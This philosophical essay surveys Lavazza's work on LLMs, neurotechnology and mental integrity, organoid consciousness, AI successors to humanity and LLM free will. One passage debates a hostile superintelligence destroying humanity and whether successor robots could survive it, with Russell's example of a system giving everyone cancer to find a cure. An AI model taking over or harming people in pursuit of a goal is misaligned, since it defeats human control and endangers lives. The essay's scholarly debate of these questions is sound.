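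In the survey, the authors doubted that LLMs could produce fully original content. Their judgement was about the models of early 2023, and later systems have made it out of date. They also raised two policy ideas that do not depend on how capable the models are. They proposed that independent international bodies check the models for security flaws, and asked whether states should fund open models to prevent a few companies from shaping everyone's opinions.

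Farina and Lavazza wrote another joint paper, *Machine learning in human creativity* (2024), with Giuseppe Sartori, who had organised the Padua conferences with Lavazza, and the computer scientist Witold Pedrycz. They review what deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, can do in visual art, writing, music and identifying the author of a text. They argue that pessimism is of little use because these systems are here to stay, and that people should weigh the benefits and limits in each field. This is sensible advice, but they do not say which uses to welcome and which to resist.

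Lavazza has since developed the expertise effect further in "Generative AI as a Knowledge Distribution System", a paper forthcoming in *Social Epistemology*. In 2023 the worry was that a chatbot might mislead its user. The new paper treats generative AI as infrastructure that controls access to knowledge on a large scale and so influences what counts as credible in science. If thousands of researchers rely on the same few systems to summarise their fields, even a good study that those systems leave out may have little effect. Lavazza has also asked whether LLMs could have free will, which the 2023 survey did not consider.

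### Devices that join the mind

Lavazza (2024) returns to the extended mind thesis in *The 'NeuroGate'*. Pegaso's record lists him as the only author, but he may have had co-authors. The abstract uses "we", and university repositories sometimes omit co-authors from other institutions, as Padua's entry for the creativity paper does by listing only Sartori. The paper starts from brain-machine interfaces, which connect the brain to a computer, and neuromorphic computing, which builds hardware modelled on the brain's networks of neurons. It then discusses a hypothetical complete integration of human and computer, which Lavazza expects to become real soon.

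Lavazza thinks this scenario supports the extended mind thesis. An implant that is always on and exchanges signals directly with the brain would indeed meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions much better than a notebook. According to a forthcoming paper on extended memory, brain-like memory devices could complement and extend biological memory. But an imagined device can only illustrate the thesis, since a critic who regards the notebook as a tool that the mind uses can say the same of the implant.

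The risks do not depend on which side of that argument is right. A device that can record memories threatens mental privacy, which is control over who can find out what one is thinking, and one that can write memories threatens mental integrity, which is freedom from unwanted interference with one's mental life. Lavazza had been concerned with both since at least 2018, before his papers with Farina, when he wrote about the moral requirements for any neural prosthesis. In 2023 he and Rodolfo Giorgi tried to define what a right to mental integrity would protect, including the first-person point of view and the autonomy to make moral choices and construct one's own life story.

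Farina's main subject complicates Lavazza's here. Inglese and Lavazza (2021), in an article on people who are unable or unwilling to be shielded from neurotechnology, had already noted that if minds extend into machines, it is hard to say where the protected area ends. If a phone is part of its owner's mind, an advertiser who tracks the phone may be violating mental privacy, and a right designed for brain implants then covers much of daily life. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* (Tesink, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) is about what the thesis implies for the right. One solution would be to protect the brain more strongly than the devices attached to it, but that gives up some of the equality between notebook and memory that made the thesis attractive.

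The practical question is who will own the devices and the network that connects them. Lavazza and co-authors (2025), writing about Neuralink, observe that researchers first developed neurotechnologies for patients with motor or psychiatric conditions, and that private companies are now drawn to uses outside medicine. "6G and Embodied AI", published in *Neuroethics* in 2026, considers how combining 6G, the coming generation of wireless technology, with embodied AI might reshape AI. Embodied AI acts in the physical world through a robot or another machine. The paper also considers the benefits and risks for minds that extend further and further. PhilPeople lists it on Lavazza's page without naming co-authors, so Farina's part in it is uncertain. A faster connection would make a distant machine as available as a notebook in a pocket. But the network's operator could watch the traffic or cut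 it off, a power that the seller of a notebook does not have.

### Asking a chatbot to help with an apology

Lavazza is the sole author of his 2025 commentary on the philosopher Davide Battisti, according to the Unipegaso repository. Battisti writes about people who use AI to write to a romantic partner. He proposes a standard of "second-person authenticity", on which it matters to the partner that the words really come from the other person. If a man hurts his girlfriend and asks a chatbot to write his apology, the message may be better than anything he could have written. But she wanted him to think about what he did and find the words himself, so if a machine did that for him, she hasn't received a real apology.

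Lavazza accepts that this concern is serious but denies that a chatbot's help must have this effect. If the man uses it reflectively and remains a co-author, he may engage with the moral problem more deeply than he would have alone. He might reject a draft because it makes excuses, and realise that he had been making them too. Lavazza draws on Kant's idea that an action gets its moral worth from the will behind it, which applies to a clumsy writer who sincerely wants to make amends. He also draws on the idea of the extended mind to argue that if the chatbot is working as part of the man's own thinking, the words are less foreign to him than Battisti supposes.

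The first argument is better than the second. A chatbot consulted once, after a quarrel, does not meet the conditions that the notebook met. *Doom Researching* reports that Clark himself has called for "extended cognitive hygiene", the critical habits people need for outside help to strengthen their thinking rather than replace it. Lavazza's requirement of reflection serves the same purpose, and it does not depend on where the mind ends.

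The girlfriend still has a problem, because she sees only the finished message and cannot tell whether the man struggled over six drafts or pasted the first one. Lavazza and Garasic's case for disclosing the use of cognitive enhancers applies here too, since a partner has at least as strong a claim to know as a rival in a competition. An apology that admits to the chatbot's help would come closer to Battisti's standard.

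## Can lab-grown brain tissue or AI have a mind or moral status, in Lavazza's view?

Lavazza treats sentience, the capacity to feel, as the clearest basis for moral status. He thinks lab-grown brain tissue may one day be sentient and is agnostic about whether a machine could be. He and Murilo Vilaça have argued that machines without feelings could have a lesser kind of moral status if they behaved well.

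### Cerebral organoids

Researchers grow brain organoids to study brain diseases and test drugs on human tissue. An organoid has no blood vessels, so it grows to only a few millimetres across, but its neurons connect and fire. In 2019 Alysson Muotri's laboratory at the University of California San Diego trained a computer model to estimate the age of premature babies from their brain waves, then gave it recordings from organoids. The model's estimates roughly tracked the organoids' real age.

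Lavazza has taken this likeness as a reason to start the ethical debate early. But the likeness is weak evidence that an organoid feels anything, because an organoid has no body or senses, and tissue can produce the same rhythm as a baby's brain without having any of the baby's experiences.

A better test would look for consciousness more directly. In 2018 Lavazza and Marcello Massimini, a neuroscientist at the University of Milan, suggested adapting a test that Massimini's group had developed for brain-injured patients who cannot communicate. Doctors send a magnetic pulse into the brain, record how the electrical response spreads, and calculate how far a computer can compress the recording. In a conscious brain the pulse sets off a varied response across many areas, which compresses poorly. In deep sleep or under anaesthesia the response is simpler. Lavazza and Massimini thought researchers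 could in principle obtain the same score, called the perturbational complexity index, from an organoid.

Researchers trust the index because they checked it on people who could report whether they had been conscious, which no organoid can do. A high score would show that the tissue responds in a complex way, but researchers would still have to assume that complexity means the same thing in a tiny cluster of cells as in a whole brain.

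In 2020 Lavazza argued that if an organoid could feel pain, it would have moral status, because it would have an interest in not suffering that counts for its own sake. Nobody has shown that any organoid feels pain, but he thought the possibility serious enough to discuss limits on research. He was most wary of experiments that use organoids to find out how consciousness arises, and concluded that they are probably not morally acceptable. Such an experiment might succeed only by creating a conscious being to experiment on.

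He returned to the subject in a 2026 commentary on a review by Van Gyseghem and colleagues. The review considers whether rudimentary forms of consciousness might emerge in these cultures. According to the PhilPeople entry, Lavazza finds the review valuable and wants neuroethics to be better integrated with research on organoid consciousness.

### The case for artificial successors

Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, imagine that climate change or incurable viruses are slowly making the Earth uninhabitable for humans, and that it is too late to stop this. They argue that humanity has intrinsic value, which extinction would destroy, and that we should therefore try to save part of it by building humanoid robots that use AI to carry on human traits. They want humanity itself to survive, and they propose these successors only as a fallback.

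Lavazza and Vilaça base their account of humanity's value on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who holds that a thing is important to the extent that it contributes to the value of the whole it belongs to. If nothing outside the Earth has value, then life on Earth accounts for all the value in the universe, and most people assume that humans account for the largest share. Lavazza and Vilaça add that if aliens exist, human knowledge could be a gift to any who arrived after we had gone.

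Kahane's argument supports the claim that humans are important, but not that their existence is good. As Kahane points out, a pessimist can agree that life on Earth has intrinsic value and still think that value is negative. David Benatar, who believes that suffering outweighs the good in any possible life, could accept Kahane's reasoning and welcome extinction. Lavazza and Vilaça mention this kind of pessimism but do not try to refute it in detail, so their first premise is an assumption, though most readers will share it.

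They qualify the second premise, crediting the point to an anonymous reviewer. If other sentient animals outlived us, their lives would still have value, and they might evolve into self-conscious beings. Human extinction would then destroy most but not all of the value on Earth.

Lavazza and Vilaça use Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* to explain what a successor might be like. In the novel, a mother fears that her sick daughter, Josie, will die, and commissions a perfect likeness of the girl. Klara, the family's robot, is to learn Josie's manner and attitudes and take her place. Lavazza and Vilaça imagine robots that similarly pick up a person's voice, posture, knowledge, tastes and affections. They think designers would load the person's memories as stories, images, sounds and smells, and work out character traits from the person's history, rather than copy the brain directly.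 Other successors would not be based on any particular person and would start with general knowledge and typical human experiences.

Nobody could build billions of such robots, so somebody would have to decide whom to copy. Lavazza and Vilaça wonder whether to prefer the young, the old because they have experienced more, or writers because they can express a wide range of feelings, and whether to exclude criminals. A society made up entirely of kind, submissive Klaras might not do well. Lavazza and Vilaça doubt that a majority vote could settle these questions and propose an "ultimate algorithm", a machine-learning system that would select both the traits and the people. Citizens could vote to let it decide.

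They accept that data and designers can be biased, and they require the system to be fair and its reasoning open to inspection. But a learning system needs people to give it a goal or examples of good outcomes. People who disagree about what makes a good person would also disagree about how to train the algorithm.

### Would the successors be conscious?

Whether the successors would preserve much of humanity's value depends on whether they could feel anything. According to computationalism, a mental ability consists of parts that each follow an algorithm, so it does not matter whether the parts are neurons or silicon chips. A machine with the same internal organisation as a conscious brain would then be conscious too. Lavazza and Vilaça, following the philosopher Susan Schneider, object that this rests on strong assumptions that are far from obvious. They add that being able to imagine replacing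 someone's neurons with chips one at a time does not show that engineers could do it.

The second objection is about engineering, and a computationalist could accept it, since computationalists claim only that the right machine would be conscious if it existed. The first objection leaves open whether a machine could be conscious. Lavazza and Vilaça therefore do not rule out machine consciousness, but they think it might first appear in a few supercomputers, too few to form a population and not copies of anyone.

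Schneider and Edwin Turner, an astrophysicist, have proposed a test for consciousness in machines. For example, an examiner asks the machine whether it thinks of itself as something more than its physical parts, and how it understands reincarnation or swapping bodies. Lavazza and Vilaça think advanced LLMs could easily pass if their developers did not restrict their answers. But passing would not prove that a machine is conscious, because it might be what philosophers call a zombie, a being that behaves as if it were conscious but feels nothing.

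A pass from an LLM is also unreliable because the model has learned from huge numbers of human descriptions of inner life and can reproduce them whether or not it has one itself. Schneider and Turner foresaw this problem and required examiners to keep the machine from learning about consciousness before the test, a condition that a model trained on the internet cannot meet.

### "Moral agents sui generis"

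Lavazza and Vilaça next suppose that the successors feel nothing and argue that they would still be worth creating. The robots might behave morally without moral motives in the usual sense. In the novel, for example, Klara gives up a component she needs to function, believing that the Sun will help Josie in return. The robots could also try to restart life from chemicals, or speed up the evolution of simple organisms, until sentient beings like us existed again. For these reasons, Lavazza and Vilaça call them "moral agents sui generis" (of their own kind) and suggest that they could have some degree of moral status. Their value would lie between a tool's and a person's.

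The argument is better at showing that a machine has value than that it has moral status. A machine that could bring back sentient life would be extremely valuable, but so would a well-stocked seed bank, which cannot be wronged. A robot needs interests of its own to have moral status, and behaving well towards others does not give it any. Lavazza's case for organoids avoids this difficulty because a culture of cells that felt pain would have an interest in the pain ending, even if the culture never benefited anyone.

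### Glannon's objections

The philosopher Walter Glannon asked whether value could come from such successors, and whether they would be a categorically different kind of being. In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) reply that non-sentient robots could be witnesses to human achievements and could help to bring conscious life back. On the second point, they cite an experiment by Mei and colleagues, who gave chatbots a personality questionnaire and behavioural tests of trust, fairness, cooperation and attitudes to risk. GPT-4's results closely resembled those of people sampled at random from many countries. The experiment is relevant to whether successors could act like us, but Glannon's doubt was about what they would be. A being without consciousness could produce the same results.

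Glannon also raised the "freedom to fall". If an algorithm selects only good dispositions, the successors may be unable to choose wrongly, and it is not clear that this would make them better than fallible humans. Lavazza and Vilaça answer that no machine is infallible. They would want the robots to have enough freedom to cope with a changing world, and robots with that freedom could still go wrong. This meets the objection, but robots free enough to fall might also lose the virtues for which the algorithm chose them.

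Lavazza and Vilaça partly concede Glannon's last point. Successors designed around human concepts might not be much better than humans, while human standards would not apply to successors that were totally different. They respond that people have made real moral progress without a perfect standard, and that better tools might speed it up.

### Erler's objections and the hostile superintelligence

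In the original paper, Lavazza and Vilaça had already considered that the plan could fail if a superintelligent AI destroyed humanity and stopped anyone from creating successors. They replied that if enough successors were ready in time, their network might defeat the AI. The AI might also kill everyone without trying to seize all the world's computing resources, which would leave room for the successors. Failing that, the AI would itself be a "super-successor", since humans had made and educated it. Lavazza and Vilaça compared it to Cain, who killed his brother but whose descendants included both good and bad people.

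Alexandre Erler (2024) criticizes these answers in *AI Successors Worth Creating?*. A network that could stop a hostile superintelligence would be a powerful and safe AI, and its builders could use it to prevent the extinction in the first place. Hoping that the hostile AI will spare the successors is a poor safeguard, because it leaves the decision to that AI. As for the super-successor, Erler borrows the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example of a system that gives everyone cancer to find a cure as fast as possible. There is little reason to expect such a single-minded tool to carry on what was best in us.

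Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, object to the word "rogue", which they think makes an AI sound like a conscious being that has decided to act dishonestly. They prefer to speak of AI that no longer serves human interests. But Erler had described the dangerous system as typically non-conscious, and his argument works equally well in their terms. They also rightly point out that an AI built to save humanity could go wrong, but this does not explain how the successors would survive an attack that humans could not prevent.

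Erler also worried that Lavazza and Vilaça accept extinction too quickly and that the effort would be better spent on preventing it. They reply that humanity can do both, just as people take out insurance against events they try to avoid. Erler had already granted that making no plans for the worst case would be irresponsible. The remaining question is how to divide limited money and talent between the two, and neither side gives figures.

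His most serious objection is that successors without conscious experience might have little value. He allows that, on some theories of personal identity, a robot with someone's memories and desires could be that person, so people might survive human extinction. But he asks who would want extra years as a sleepwalker, even one who wrote novels or played the piano superbly. For the same reason, a world of unconscious machines seems to him to have little value, even if they kept advancing science. He suggests reading the proposal as a case for developing conscious AI.

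Lavazza and Vilaça agree that a zombie AI would not preserve the value that human beings have. Their robots would matter chiefly because they could work towards new conscious life. Lavazza and Vilaça also suggest a hybrid successor that combines digital devices with human brain organoids, and hope that research on such systems will help clarify consciousness and moral status. That hope is in tension with Lavazza's 2020 view that it was probably wrong to use organoids to study how consciousness arises. They say they are aware of the ethical issues, but do not explain when the fear of extinction would outweigh them.

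### The charge of "digital eugenics"

Émile Torres, a philosopher who studies the ethics of human extinction, objected to the successors paper in a footnote to a 2025 article. Torres recommended the paper to readers who want to know what artificial descendants might be like, but rejected the "digital eugenics" it explores, a term borrowed from the physicist Max Tegmark. In the footnote, Torres did not argue against any of the paper's premises.

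Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, answers that the label is false as well as damaging. Torres had written in another article that digital eugenicists want to "do away with biology altogether". Lavazza and Vilaça do not want that. The robots they describe would be used only if biological humans could not survive, and might try to bring biological life back.

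Vilaça is right about that definition. But "eugenics" can also mean, more loosely, selecting which human traits to pass on, and the successors paper does propose an algorithm to choose traits and people. Torres could have based a real objection on that.

The quarrel over the label also obscures a deeper disagreement. Torres holds, with some qualifications, that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On that view, an empty Earth would not be a further loss, and replacing the dead with robots would not make up for any of the harm.

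### Free will in large language models

The successors paper leaves open what robots might feel. *Minds of their own?* (2026), which PhilPeople lists among Lavazza's papers, examines whether LLMs and autonomous AI agents have free will by comparing their cognitive abilities with the legal criteria for responsibility. The approach resembles Lavazza's earlier attempt to measure free will in people through psychological tests. According to the abstract, models such as GPT-4 perform at a human-like level in moral reasoning, social cognition, theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe and want) and anticipatory reflection (thinking ahead).

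GPT-4 came out in 2023, and far more capable models have since replaced it, so its results are now best read as a minimum. They also cover only part of what a court usually asks, which is whether the defendant understood that the act was wrong and whether the defendant could control it. Success in moral reasoning is evidence of understanding. But Bruno, the man who hits back in Lavazza and Inglese's bar example, could explain why hitting was wrong and still struggled to stop. Likewise, a model that answers moral questions well may act differently when it works as an agent.

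Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychologist at Aalto University in Finland, goes further and argues that some LLM agents already have "functional free will". To have it, he says, an agent must have goals, face real alternatives and control its actions. His two examples are an imaginary killer drone and Voyager, an LLM-based program that plays the video game Minecraft, sets itself goals and revises its plans when they fail. He thinks we cannot explain what either does without supposing that it has intentions and chooses between options.

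Martela builds on the work of Dennett and the philosopher Christian List. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) argues that we should ask whether, in explaining a system's behaviour, we have good reasons to regard it as an agent that makes choices, rather than look for a mysterious property or demand that the algorithm be unpredictable. Martela does not infer that Voyager is conscious, or that it could have acted otherwise under exactly the same physical conditions.

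*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) takes the opposite view. An LLM calculates how probable each possible next word is, and the software often picks one partly at random. The paper argues that this randomness does not amount to choice. Lavazza would presumably agree, since he does not count a choice made by rolling a die as free. The paper also argues that responsibility requires an agent that acts for reasons, stands by its commitments, and has thoughts that are about things in their own right. A map is about Naples only because people use it that way, and the paper holds that an LLM's words similarly get their meaning from us.

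Their point about randomness is convincing, but it does not refute List or Martela, who do not base free will on chance. The claim that a statistical description fully captures what an LLM does is less decisive than it looks, because a complete physical description of a human brain would not mention reasons either, and most of us would still say that people act for reasons. Much of the argument therefore depends on the distinction between borrowed and original meaning, which Dennett rejected.

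The two sides also use the idea of free will for different purposes. Martela uses it to explain and predict what an agent does, while *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* is about whether anyone can hold the agent responsible. Voyager might well have goals in Martela's sense without deserving blame for anything. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, Martela says that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they instruct an AI how to behave, and that they need to know enough moral philosophy to teach it to choose well in difficult cases. Someone who denies that LLMs have free will has at least as much reason to want developers to know this much moral philosophy, since the responsibility would then fall entirely on people.
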